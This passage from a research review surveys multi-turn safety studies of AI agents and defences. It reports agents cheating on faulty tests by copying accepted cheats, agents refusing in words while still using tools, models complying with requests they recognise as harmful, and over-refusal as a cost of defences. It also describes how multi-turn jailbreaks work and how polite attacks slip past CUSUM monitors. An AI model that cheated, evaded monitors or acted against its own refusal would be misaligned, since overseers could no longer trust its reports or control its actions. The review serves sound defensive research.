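GLM had seemed resistant because its own summaries usually kept the rule, but it was much less reliable with summaries from the other two models. Chen concludes that the summarizer causes the failure, not the agent. However, the agent also made some difference, since the rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% across agents.

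Most of the loss involved rules that a model could not have known from training. Summarizing raised violations of company policies, such as a spending limit or a required region for new software, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing someone's Social Security number, by only six points. The models' trained safety behavior mostly survived because it is in the weights, which summarizing does not change.

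A single summary can remove a rule completely, so the change for one agent is sudden. Each further summary is another chance to lose the rule, and violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. Average compliance across many agents might therefore appear to decline gradually.

The 30% figure partly reflects how short the summaries were. Violations rose from 7% to 28% as Chen reduced the summary limit from 300 words to 15. But when Chen tested LangMem, existing software for managing an agent's memory, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM in 70%. Reinserting the rule word for word after every summary prevented all violations in the main experiment and added about 47 tokens.

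### Agents that refuse and then continue

An agent can also act against its own stated refusal while that refusal is still in its context. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven older models access to files and let them run for up to ten turns. One task was to delete a patient's record for fun. Four of the seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, refused in words but used their tools anyway. In one run, the agent called the request unethical and illegal, repeatedly read the patient database, and then tried to run code that would remove the record.

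Yu and colleagues call this safety drift and attribute it to the design of the agent's control loop. A refusal was only text and did not end the task, so the software prompted the model for another action. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by running the same models in a loop that stops after a refusal.

The study also used only four tasks. The result for the deletion request comes from one run per model, and the study counted any tool use as unsafe, even reading a file. Yu and colleagues say their measure captures a mismatch between words and actions within a run and does not directly measure drift over time. The measure therefore cannot show that the models would have become less safe in a longer run.

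One harmless task, calculating an average profit, provides a limited check on whether the models also get stuck on ordinary work. Llama-3.1 kept repeating the same action on both that task and the deletion request, so its problem was partly a general inability to finish. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 got stuck on the deletion request but not on the harmless task.

### One accepted cheat can be enough

The largest of these studies is about cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. Vaid told the agents not to write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. The study included 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most using GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

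When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier programs and see whether each had been accepted or rejected. Among those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In that experiment the cheats came from live teammates, so they may have appeared more often on problems where cheating was easy. Vaid avoided this in later experiments by planting the cheats. The table shows how many agents cheated for each number of accepted cheats in the record.

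| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The first cheat accounts for 80% to 93% of the total increase. If resistance wore down at a steady rate, the second and third cheats would each have had about as much effect as the first. Luna had little room for a further increase, but Terra had plenty.

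A general decline in long contexts does not explain these results, because the tasks were short and in some experiments Vaid changed only the label on the same cheat. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Sudden changes in individual agents can still add up to a gradual change in a group. Vaid placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

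The effect depended heavily on what remained in the agent's context. In one experiment, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Among those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. On the second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

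Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task. Cheating on a test is also different from answering a harmful request, and Vaid did not test whether a precedent weakens refusals.

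### Forgetting, imitation and reward

An agent may break a rule because it no longer has the rule, because it copies earlier behavior, or because it has learned that breaking the rule is rewarded. These causes can look the same in a log of the agent's actions, but experiments can separate them.

Forgetting explains most of Chen's results, since restoring the rule restored the behavior, but it does not explain Vaid's, because every agent had the rule in its instructions.

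Vaid showed agents the same accepted cheat, described either as a teammate's work or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied it when told it was a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied it when told it was their own. The agents' own supposed conduct influenced them strongly, but no more than a teammate's did, which counts against the idea that models continue a behavior mainly to stay consistent with what they have already done.

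Some agents cheated without any example to copy. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this. Seeing six honest teammates fail also raised cheating, from 0% to 14%. These agents were adapting to what the system appeared to reward, but not through reinforcement learning, because their weights never changed.

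Reward does not explain everything either. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it. The rejected example had still shown them a method that passed the faulty test.

OpenAI's suicide hotline example could involve more than one of these causes. The model might give too little weight to a warning sign from much earlier, or it might continue the tone of its own recent replies. Researchers could test the first explanation by replaying such a conversation with the warning sign repeated near the end, and the second by replacing the model's recent replies with safer ones.

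## Can a model be made to hold its position under accumulated pressure?

Training can make a model much more resistant to gradual pressure. In *Trajectory Aware Reasoning for Multi-Turn Adversarial Conversation Evaluation*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) cut the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 74.9% to 14.5%. The protection is weaker against types of attack that were not in the training data. Researchers have also barely tested whether a more resistant model refuses too much in long, harmless conversations.

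### Why single-turn training transfers poorly

Circuit breakers, which developers train on single exchanges, stopped most single-turn attacks but did little against Crescendo. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to safety training's tendency, described earlier, to change mainly the first few tokens of a reply. Over several turns, an attacker can steer the conversation until a helpful opening is the natural continuation.

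A model may also recognize that a request is harmful and still comply. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller versions of DeepSeek's R1, a model that reasons before answering. It compared the probabilities these models gave to the words "benign" and "harmful" when classifying a request. The probabilities separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly, yet the models complied with 70% to 84% of harmful requests. In one example, another reasoning model called a request for a sexist email unethical and then wrote the email. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) reports a similar tendency in conversations with models that process both images and text.

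Single-turn training does give some protection against multi-turn attacks. Miah and colleagues also tested STAIR, a method that trains a model to reason about the safety of individual prompts. It reduced the average success rate of the seven multi-turn attacks to 31.4%. Crescendo succeeded 10.0% of the time, less often than against any other defense. However, the model fully answered only 53.1% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, down from 93.0%, so some of its resistance may come from a general reluctance to answer.

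### Training on attack conversations

The most direct remedy is to train the model on attack conversations so that it learns to refuse when the harm emerges. Ma and colleagues compared several ways of doing this using the same data. Half the conversations came from five families of multi-turn attack, including Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door, and the other half were harmless conversations of similar length and style.

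Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model on refusals for attack turns and helpful replies elsewhere. The comparison also included direct preference optimization (DPO) and two variants, MTSA and MUSE-D. X-Boundary separates harmful from harmless content in the model's activations.

In the researchers' own method, ShallowDefend, the model first writes a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. One version uses reinforcement learning to reward a correct decision on the last turn. Another rewards replies that a separate classifier judges safe, and lets the model redirect the user to something safe.

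The table shows the percentage of final replies that GPT-5-mini classified as safe. The familiar attacks come from the same five families as the training data but have new harmful goals. MHJ is the collection of human-written attacks described earlier.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, familiar attacks | Llama-3.1-8B, MHJ | Qwen3-8B, familiar attacks | Qwen3-8B, MHJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 38.0% | 49.2% | 22.3% |
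| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.4% | 55.1% | 59.9% | 35.6% |
| DPO | 61.6% | 46.7% | 80.2% | 53.6% |
| MTSA | 61.6% | 47.1% | 79.1% | 70.9% |
| MUSE-D | 61.8% | 45.3% | 87.6% | 61.5% |
| X-Boundary | 97.9% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 27.4% |
| ShallowDefend, rewarded for decision | 98.8% | 58.5% | 97.1% | 75.2% |
| ShallowDefend, rewarded for reply | 96.9% | 71.1% | 90.1% | 63.1% |

Every method did worse on MHJ, whose attacks were written by humans. X-Boundary made Llama almost completely safe against familiar attacks, but Llama still failed on nearly half of those in MHJ. Unfamiliarity explains only part of this, because MHJ was also harder for the untrained models. MHJ may also be partly familiar, since Ma and colleagues credit two of their five training families to the paper that introduced it.

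The attacks were also scripts that did not change when the model refused. A live attacker could try something else, so these figures probably overstate how safe the models would be in use. The older methods DPO, MTSA, MUSE-D and X-Boundary had almost no effect on Qwen until the researchers changed settings that had worked on Llama.

ShallowDefend's resistance came with more mistaken refusals. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 10.0% to between 20.4% and 21.6% on Llama, and from 7.2% to between 16.8% and 26.4% on Qwen. On another set, Qwen's rate rose from 15.6% to as much as 56.8%.

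Scores on six general ability tests hardly changed, but these tests bypassed the chat format, so the models never wrote an assessment or decision. The results are therefore weak evidence about any drawbacks in normal use. On a test of conversation quality, Llama's score fell from 6.20 to 5.86 or 5.21 out of 10, while Qwen's rose. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to generate the extra text.

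### Where in the conversation to refuse

Ma and colleagues rewarded only the last turn because the earlier messages in an attack are usually innocent. When they spread the reward over every turn, the model became less safe, but it also refused fewer harmless requests. They attribute this to answering the easy early turns, which came to dominate the training.

*Not All Turns Matter* makes a case for intervening earlier. Its researchers took successful attacks, removed one earlier exchange at a time, and generated a new answer to the same final message. The new answer was safe in 47.1% of cases, which suggests that a refusal at any of several points might have stopped the attack. Some answers may have changed by chance, though, since a model can answer the same conversation differently each time.

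Writing down a decision seems to matter more than assessing the user's intent. When Ma and colleagues removed the decision step but kept the assessment, Llama did worse on MHJ than with no defense. Removing the assessment did much less damage. When they replaced the model's decision with "refuse", even the untrained models replied safely every time. Replacing it with "comply" made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained models still gave mostly safe replies, so training had changed the replies as well as the decisions.

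### Reasoning about the whole conversation

Miah and colleagues' method, TRACE, asks the model to reason in more detail about where a conversation is heading. (Li and colleagues' method, also called TRACE, is a different one that learns from single-turn examples.) Before each reply, the model lists any signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or a claim of authority. It then makes the best case that the user's intent is harmless and the best case that it is harmful, and scores each from 1 to 10. It uses these to assign a risk score, which determines whether it answers fully, answers cautiously or declines.

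The training data included 4,000 attack conversations from five attack methods, 2,400 ordinary conversations, and 600 harmless conversations that move towards a sensitive subject. The last group teaches the model that a conversation can become more sensitive without becoming harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the example reasoning.

The researchers then ran seven attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, each with 120 harmful goals, and judged the replies with GPT-5.2 and each attack's own judge. TRACE was not trained on two of the attacks, Foot-in-the-Door and AMA. X-Guard and Red-Queen-Guard are older methods that also train on multi-turn attacks. The first two columns of results are averages of the rates for individual attacks.

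| Defense | Success of the five attacks in TRACE's training | Success of the two new attacks | Harmless prompts fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 64.6% | 93.0% |
| Safety reminder | 48.3% | 33.0% | 61.1% |
| X-Guard | 50.0% | 30.4% | 87.5% |
| Red-Queen-Guard | 37.3% | 37.9% | 78.8% |
| STAIR | 35.2% | 22.1% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 12.5% | 19.6% | 93.3% |

TRACE's lead over STAIR in resisting attacks shrinks from 23 percentage points on the five familiar attacks to fewer than three on the new ones, so much of that lead comes from having trained on similar attacks. Even if TRACE is no better than STAIR at stopping new attacks, it is still a substantial improvement because it answers about as many harmless prompts as the undefended model. STAIR achieves its resistance by refusing many of them.

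The same training reduced average attack success on Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%. It had little effect on Llama's general ability. Accuracy on grade-school math fell from 81.1% to 79.6%, and a broader reasoning score rose. TRACE generated an average of 251 tokens of reasoning per turn in ordinary conversations and 521 under attack, fewer than STAIR in both cases.

The attackers could respond to the model's replies, which makes these attacks a harder test than Ma and colleagues' scripts. However, the attackers did not design them to defeat TRACE. Miah and colleagues warn that someone who knew TRACE's list of manipulation signs could try to avoid them or interfere with the written reasoning.

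### R1-ALT and the Crescendo test

In and colleagues wanted to change how reasoning models think without using any multi-turn training. They attribute these models' compliance to training on math and code, which teaches them to restate a problem and then solve it. Their method adds a step between the two:

1. The model restates the request in one sentence.
2. It says whether the request is harmful and gives a one-sentence reason.
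3. If the request is harmful, it stops reasoning and refuses. Otherwise, it reasons about the problem as usual.

The R1-ALT models were fine-tuned on about 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, with harm assessments written by GPT-4o. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took about an hour on one graphics processor. After fine-tuning, the models gave harmful answers to far fewer single-turn requests and attacks. The 8B model's average rate of harmful answers fell from 83.5% to 4.8%.

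To test multi-turn resistance, the researchers used an automated version of Crescendo, with GPT-4o as the attacker and up to eight turns per attack. They tested four model sizes on ten harmful goals. GPT-4.1-mini judged the replies, and an attack counted as successful if any reply met the goal. SafeChain and STAR-1 are other ways of training reasoning models to be safer.

| Model size | R1, no safety training added | SafeChain | STAR-1 | R1-ALT |
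|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 40% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 8B | 50% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 14B | 60% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| 32B | 60% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| All sizes | 52.5% | 32.5% | 22.5% | 15% |

R1-ALT's overall attack success rate of 15% is a clear improvement on the original models' 52.5%. Its lead over STAR-1 is much less certain, because six of 40 attacks succeeded against R1-ALT and nine of 40 against STAR-1. STAR-1 also did better on the two smaller models, where no attack against it succeeded.

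The ten goals vary greatly in seriousness. They include instructions for making methamphetamine, but also a profane rant about inflation and a story in which one man cuts another with a knife. Only the attacks seeking the rant and the story succeeded on the 32B version of R1-ALT. An attack on the 14B version succeeded for a more serious goal, a manual for making a firebomb.

In and colleagues report that R1-ALT tended to identify the risk when a conversation began to shift towards harm, and then kept refusing. They attribute this to the new reasoning structure, which is plausible because the training data contained no Crescendo attacks. But they tested no other multi-turn attack, so it is unclear whether the result extends to others.

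The main drawback is mistaken refusals. The original models refused at most 2% of harmless XSTest prompts, while R1-ALT refused between 11.2% and 69.6%, with the highest rate in the smallest model. Training on 3,000 examples instead of 1,000 lowered the rate to 2.4% for both the 7B and 8B models without making them less safe in single-turn tests. However, the Crescendo results are for the version trained on 1,000 examples, so no single version has been shown to both resist Crescendo and rarely refuse harmless prompts.

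The effect on ability was small. Average scores in math and coding fell from 72.6 to 69.5 on the 7B model and rose slightly on the other four sizes. R1-ALT also needs little extra computation, because its safety assessment is one sentence long and it stops reasoning once it decides to refuse.

### Steering a conversation away from unsafe states

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, treat a conversation as a moving system and try to keep it within a safe region. They convert each user message into a list of numbers, *u*, that represents its meaning. A small neural network, *f*, then updates a running state, *x*:

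x_k = f(x_{k−1}, u_k)

Before the chat model reads message *k*, another network predicts how harmful the reply would be. Its output is

h = (probability of an unsafe reply) − (probability of the most likely safe rating)

The system blocks the message if h + η ≥ 0, where a larger η makes the filter stricter. It controls what the chat model reads and leaves the model itself unchanged. Because the state carries information from earlier turns, the filter can block a message that would look harmless on its own.

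Hu and colleagues prove that a conversation will stay safe if the filter's conditions hold for every reasonable next message. Nobody can check every such message, so in practice they treat messages from known attacks as the worst cases. The proof also assumes that the networks' predictions are correct. It does not guarantee that the chat model will never produce harmful text.

In tests with GPT-4o as the judge, the strict filter cut ActorAttack's success rate on GPT-4o from 60.0% to 3.5%, but it cut Crescendo's only from 56.5% to 26.0%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Crescendo's success rate fell from 21.5% to 12.0%.

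Results against unfamiliar attacks are mixed. When Hu and colleagues left ActorAttack out of the training data, the filter still reduced the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 42.5% to 17.5%. Miah and colleagues later tested the filter on Llama-3.1-8B with a wider range of attacks. It cut ICON's success rate from 86.7% to 7.5%, but X-Teaming's only from 90.8% to 85.8%.

The strict setting also blocks many ordinary questions. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.0% to 46.7%. A looser setting kept accuracy at 64.5% but raised Crescendo's success rate from 18.0% to 36.0%. The filter has about 115 million parameters, so it takes little compute to run.

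*BarrierSteer* (2026) uses a similar idea inside the chat model, pushing the model's activations back towards learned safe regions, much as activation capping limits movement away from the assistant persona. This avoids blocking the user's message, but it also depends on the learned boundary being in the right place.

### Reminders, earlier refusals and fresh starts

The simplest remedies change only the context. In Miah and colleagues' tests, a safety reminder reduced the average attack success rate from 74.9% to 44.0%, but the model then fully answered only 61.1% of harmless prompts. When Hu and colleagues added safety instructions to Llama-3-8B's system prompt, the Crescendo attack's success rate fell from 45.0% to 33.5%, while mistaken refusals on XSTest rose from 7.8% to 17.8%. On Microsoft's Phi-4, the instructions did not change Crescendo's success rate, and another attack succeeded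 more often.

Repeating an instruction in full may work better than giving a short reminder that refers back to it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared the two methods in simulated conversations where a model had to maintain an assigned persona. Repeating the full description helped in both moderate and high-intensity conversations, while the short reminder helped only in high-intensity ones. However, the difference between the methods was uncertain when they were compared directly, and the study did not measure safety. Reinserting a lost rule worked very well in Chen's agent experiments, but a model under attack usually still has its instructions in the context.

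Keeping earlier refusals in the conversation should also help, since inserted refusals reduced compliance in the STAR experiments. *GRAF* (2025) describes another attack that edits the conversation history, this time to remove safety warnings. A chat service can prevent this by keeping its own copy of the history.

Restarting with a clean context removes the model's earlier concessions, but it also removes its refusals and may not remove enough of the attack. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took successful attacks of up to five turns and replayed only the most recent user messages in a new conversation. For attacks of three or more turns, replaying about half of the messages was enough on average to make the same progress.

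That figure may be somewhat low, because Wei and colleagues tried each attack at several lengths and counted the shortest that worked, which gave it several chances to succeed. Still, deleting old messages is unlikely to stop an attacker who can continue with the later ones. The study did not test fresh starts as a defense or measure how much useful information an ordinary user would lose.

### Refusals in long, harmless conversations

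A model that holds its position against an attacker may also persist in a mistaken refusal. Suppose a model refuses a nurse's question about dangerous drug doses, and the nurse explains that the question is about patient safety. An attacker might send the same explanation. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether models become helpful after a user clarifies a harmless request, and notes that earlier studies usually report overall refusal rates without tracking what happens over a conversation.

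The tests of the defenses described here have the same gap, because Ma, Miah, In, Hu and their colleagues all measured mistaken refusals mainly with separate harmless prompts. Miah and colleagues came closest to a longer test. In harmless conversations, TRACE found signs of manipulation in almost none of the turns. Under attack, the share rose from 4% at the first turn to 85% at the seventh. But Miah and colleagues counted those signs rather than refusals, and they tested sensitive subjects separately with single prompts.

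A better test would pair each attack with a harmless conversation of the same length on the same subject. In some of these conversations, the user would have to clear up a misunderstanding. Researchers could then compare refusals turn by turn to see whether a defense responds to harmful intent or just becomes more cautious as a sensitive conversation continues.

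## Can a monitor that adds up evidence catch what per-turn checks miss?

A monitor that adds up evidence can catch an attack that passes every per-turn check, but only if the attack's messages look at least slightly more suspicious than ordinary ones. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested such a monitor on polite four-turn attacks, and the monitor missed almost nine in ten of the successful ones. A monitor that reads the whole conversation can detect intent that no single message reveals, though it usually costs more to run. If attacks are rare enough, nearly all alarms from either kind of monitor will be false.

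An accumulator monitor scores each turn and keeps a running total. A reader monitor instead uses a classifier, usually another language model, to judge the whole conversation so far after every new message.

### How CUSUM adds up small signals

The best-known accumulator is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 as a method of continuous inspection. Suppose turn *t* gets a suspicion score *s*ₜ, and ordinary turns score about *k*, the baseline. If an attack began at turn *j*, the evidence since then is

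(s_j − k) + … + (s_t − k)

The monitor doesn't know when an attack began, or whether there is one, so it uses the starting point that gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative. It doesn't have to try every starting point again at each turn. The largest sum either extends the largest sum from the turn before or starts afresh, so

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + s_t − k)

with G₀ = 0. The monitor raises an alarm when *G* reaches a set level *A*. Because *G* cannot fall below zero, an attacker gains nothing by opening with a long stretch of harmless messages.

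Suppose an attack's messages score 0.8 above the baseline on average. The cumulative monitor raises an alarm at 4, and a per-turn check fires only if one message scores at least 3 above the baseline.

| Turn | Attack: score above baseline | Attack: running total | Ordinary chat: score above baseline | Ordinary chat: running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
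| 3 | 0.5 | 2.2 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | −0.6 | 0 |

CUSUM raises the alarm at the fifth turn, while the per-turn check never fires. In general, the delay is roughly the alarm level divided by the average excess score, so an attack with half the excess takes twice as long to detect. Lowering the alarm level shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

A per-turn limit of τ allows a total score of up to *n*τ over *n* turns. CUSUM raises an alarm if the total reaches *A* + *nk*, which is a much tighter limit when *k* is well below τ. But this limit still grows with the length of the conversation, so an attacker whose messages score no higher than ordinary ones can continue almost indefinitely.

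Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms are very rare, CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the shortest possible among rules with equally rare false alarms, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal. In its standard form, this guarantee assumes that turns are independent and that each score is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more likely the turn is in an attack than in an ordinary conversation, which makes the average score negative before an attack and positive once it begins. Turns in a conversation are not independent, and the guarantee does not apply if the average doesn't rise when an attack begins.

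### Why averaging hides a late attack

A simpler monitor might average the scores instead. Suppose a conversation has 18 harmless turns that score 0.1 each and then two that score 0.9. The average is only 0.18, and weights that rise evenly from 1 on the first turn to 2 on the last raise it to just 0.21. A longer harmless opening would lower the average further. CUSUM with a baseline of 0.2 would reach 1.4 after the two suspicious turns, whether 18 or 180 harmless ones came before.

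Averaging also doesn't account for persistence. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that if every turn has the same score, any weighted average equals that score, however long the conversation. With a blocking threshold of 0.7, an attack that scores 0.5 at every turn never triggers a block.

Corll proposes a different formula for filters that have to decide without calling another language model. The filter searches each message for suspicious phrases in several categories, such as claims that an administrator has given permission, and adds up the weights of the categories it finds. It then scores the conversation:

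score = highest turn score + 0.45 × (share of turns with a match) + 0.15 × (number of categories − 1) + bonuses

The bonuses are for steadily rising scores and for near-identical messages. Four turns that each score 0.5 in the same category now score 0.95 together, which triggers a block.

In a test on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, nearly all of them real ChatGPT chats, the filter caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of the harmless conversations. Corll does not report how early in an attack the filter would block it.

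The formula accumulates less evidence than its name suggests because it uses the share of turns that match, which is an average. Two matches in two turns add as much to the score as 20 in 20, and harmless opening turns lower it. Such openings account for 15 of the 54 missed attacks.

The attacks were also well suited to the filter, because Corll assembled 579 of them from sentences that fit the filter's own categories. The filter caught none of the attacks in a separate Crescendo-style collection. Corll excludes that collection from the main results because its attacks use deliberately innocent language, which phrase matching cannot detect. The 90.8% therefore doesn't apply to the gradual attacks for which a cumulative monitor is most needed.

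### Raising the alarm before the model complies

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to a model's activations instead of its text. At each turn, it runs the conversation so far through Qwen2.5-7B and records the model's activations just before the reply. A small network uses these to estimate the probability that the model is about to comply with an attack. CUSUM then adds up the log-odds of this probability, using the average for harmless conversations as the baseline.

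When the running total approaches the alarm level, SafeDream simulates how the activations might change over the next three turns. It runs eight simulations with messages drawn from attacks and eight with messages drawn from harmless chats. If the totals in the two groups diverge enough, it raises the alarm early.

Yan and colleagues tested the system on three collections of attacks, each paired with harmless conversations on the same topics. The lead is the number of turns between the alarm and the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers labeled harmful.

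| Attack collection | Attacks detected | False alarms | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| SafeDialBench | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 turns |
| SafeMTData | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 turns |

Five guard models that check each turn separately raised the alarm, on average, after the harmful reply. Whether SafeDream raises it before that reply depends on how one defines "harmful". If one classifier's verdict is enough to count a reply as harmful, SafeDream's alarm on XGuard-Train came an average of 1.53 turns after that reply.

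Removing CUSUM raised detection on XGuard-Train to 93.8% and the lead to 1.49 turns, but it also raised false alarms from 7.9% to 13.8%. Adding up scores therefore reduced both correct and false alarms, and a fair comparison would set both versions to the same false-alarm rate. Some of these tests must also have changed other parts of the system. Removing the simulations raised false alarms to 10.2%, but taking away one of two triggers cannot cause more alarms if everything else stays the same.

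SafeDream also partly reads the conversation as a whole, since the activations at each turn depend on everything said so far. Its performance depends heavily on the order of the turns. Shuffling them lowered its AUROC, the chance that an attack scores higher than a harmless conversation, from 0.908 to 0.633.

False alarms may be more common in real use than in these tests. GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations, and Yan and colleagues replaced any that a safety classifier flagged, which removed some of the hardest cases. The conversations in XGuard-Train also average only about five turns, and false alarms would probably become more common in longer chats. With the baseline set at the harmless average, random variation would eventually push the running total to any alarm level. The system also needs access to a model's activations, and Yan and colleagues tested it on only one model.

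### When there is nothing to add

A monitor that adds up evidence can amplify a small difference between attacks and ordinary text, but it can't create one. *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) demonstrates this with prompt injection. Each attack hid four small instructions at different points in an agent's task. In one group of tasks, the four instructions together would make the agent send private code to the attacker.

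A fixed detector scored each piece of text from 0 to 1 and flagged anything at 0.50 or above. Harmless text typically scored about 0.43, which Corll used as the CUSUM baseline. An unflagged instruction could therefore add at most about 0.07 to the running total, and four could add at most about 0.28. Instructions that scored below 0.43 added nothing, however many there were.

In the code-stealing tasks, the hidden instructions usually raised the running total more than harmless insertions did, with an AUROC of 0.708. The highest single score did not separate the two groups (0.417), so the signal came from accumulation. The evidence is very thin, though, coming from four attacks on three tasks and six harmless comparisons. Corll presents the result as a demonstration of the mechanism and gives no detection delay or false-alarm rate for a working monitor.

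The method failed when the hidden instructions were to do something else, such as download a file. The detector scored harmful and harmless insertions almost the same, and all three attacks added zero to the running total. Corll tried baselines from 0.25 to 0.50, but the hidden instructions never added more than the harmless insertions did.

Pratap and colleagues found a similar failure on a much larger scale. They ran 6,000 four-turn conversations on six open models. Each attack split a harmful goal into messages that looked innocent individually. The models gave a harmful answer in 2,526 conversations, and the CUSUM monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of those, or 12.11%. It raised alarms at a slightly higher rate in the conversations that Pratap and colleagues count as clean (523 of 3,474, or 15.1%).

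The 15.1% may overstate the problem of false alarms. "Clean" here means that the attack did not succeed, so some of those alarms may have correctly identified a failing attack or stopped an attack before it could succeed. Even if all 523 alarms had stopped attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the monitor would still have caught only 27% of successful attacks.

Pratap and colleagues say CUSUM had nothing to add up because the polite messages' scores stayed in the ordinary range. This is plausible, but they infer it from the pattern of alarms, and the test's design could also have contributed. Half the runs used a keyword scorer, which misses harmful goals expressed in other words, and the results combine these runs with those scored by a language model. Four turns also leave little time for evidence to build up. The attack in the invented example would also have gone undetected, since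 its total was only 3.2 after four turns.

The audit also departs from the monitor's original design. In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed sequential monitors that read the whole conversation so far after each message. They reported 93% success on their own benchmark but did not specify a rule for adding up scores, so Pratap and colleagues chose CUSUM. The result is strong evidence against adding up weak per-turn scores, but much weaker evidence against monitors that read the whole conversation.

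### Would better scores solve the problem?

Better scores would help only if they accounted for the earlier conversation, because a message like the fourth one in the Winter War example looks harmless by itself.

A scorer that reads the context can recognize the harmful meaning, but this changes what the accumulator should add. Let *L*ₜ be the log-odds that a conversation is an attack, given everything up to turn *t*. The new evidence from that turn is *L*ₜ − *L*ₜ₋₁, and over *n* turns the new evidence adds up to

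(L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₁) + … + (Lₙ − Lₙ₋₁) = Lₙ − L₀

When an accumulator adds up the changes in judgment from turn to turn, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the judgment of the whole conversation minus the starting point. With ideal scores and no reset, it would therefore do no more than a monitor that reads the whole conversation. If it added up the judgments themselves, it would count an early suspicious message again at every later turn, as SafeDream may do to some extent.

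Accumulating evidence can still help because real readers make mistakes. If an alarm requires several suspicious judgments, a single error won't trigger it. This fits the SafeDream result, in which the main benefit of CUSUM was fewer false alarms.

### Reading the whole conversation

*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor called STREAM. It is a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 2,177 attack conversations in which people had labeled every turn for harmful intent. When STREAM detects a risk, it adds a warning to the user's message, and the main model decides how to respond. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 with different monitors.

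| Monitor | Crescendo | ActorAttack | X-Teaming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 62% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Same small model, without the extra training | 82% | 58% | 98% | 79.3% |
| Granite Guardian, a general safety classifier | 64% | 36% | 98% | 66.0% |
| STREAM | 18% | 14% | 90% | 40.7% |

All three monitors read the conversation, so access to the full text is not enough. A monitor also has to recognize the pattern of an attack. STREAM's training data included ActorAttack conversations, which probably helped it against that attack, but it did little against X-Teaming. Its warnings also made GPT-4.1 worse at ordinary work, lowering its accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test from 91.3% to 87.2%.

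A monitor can also judge a conversation through several narrow checks. *Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to check what a request would achieve, whether the user claims unverified authority, whether the conversation is escalating, and whether the proposed reply is harmful. Any one check can block the exchange.

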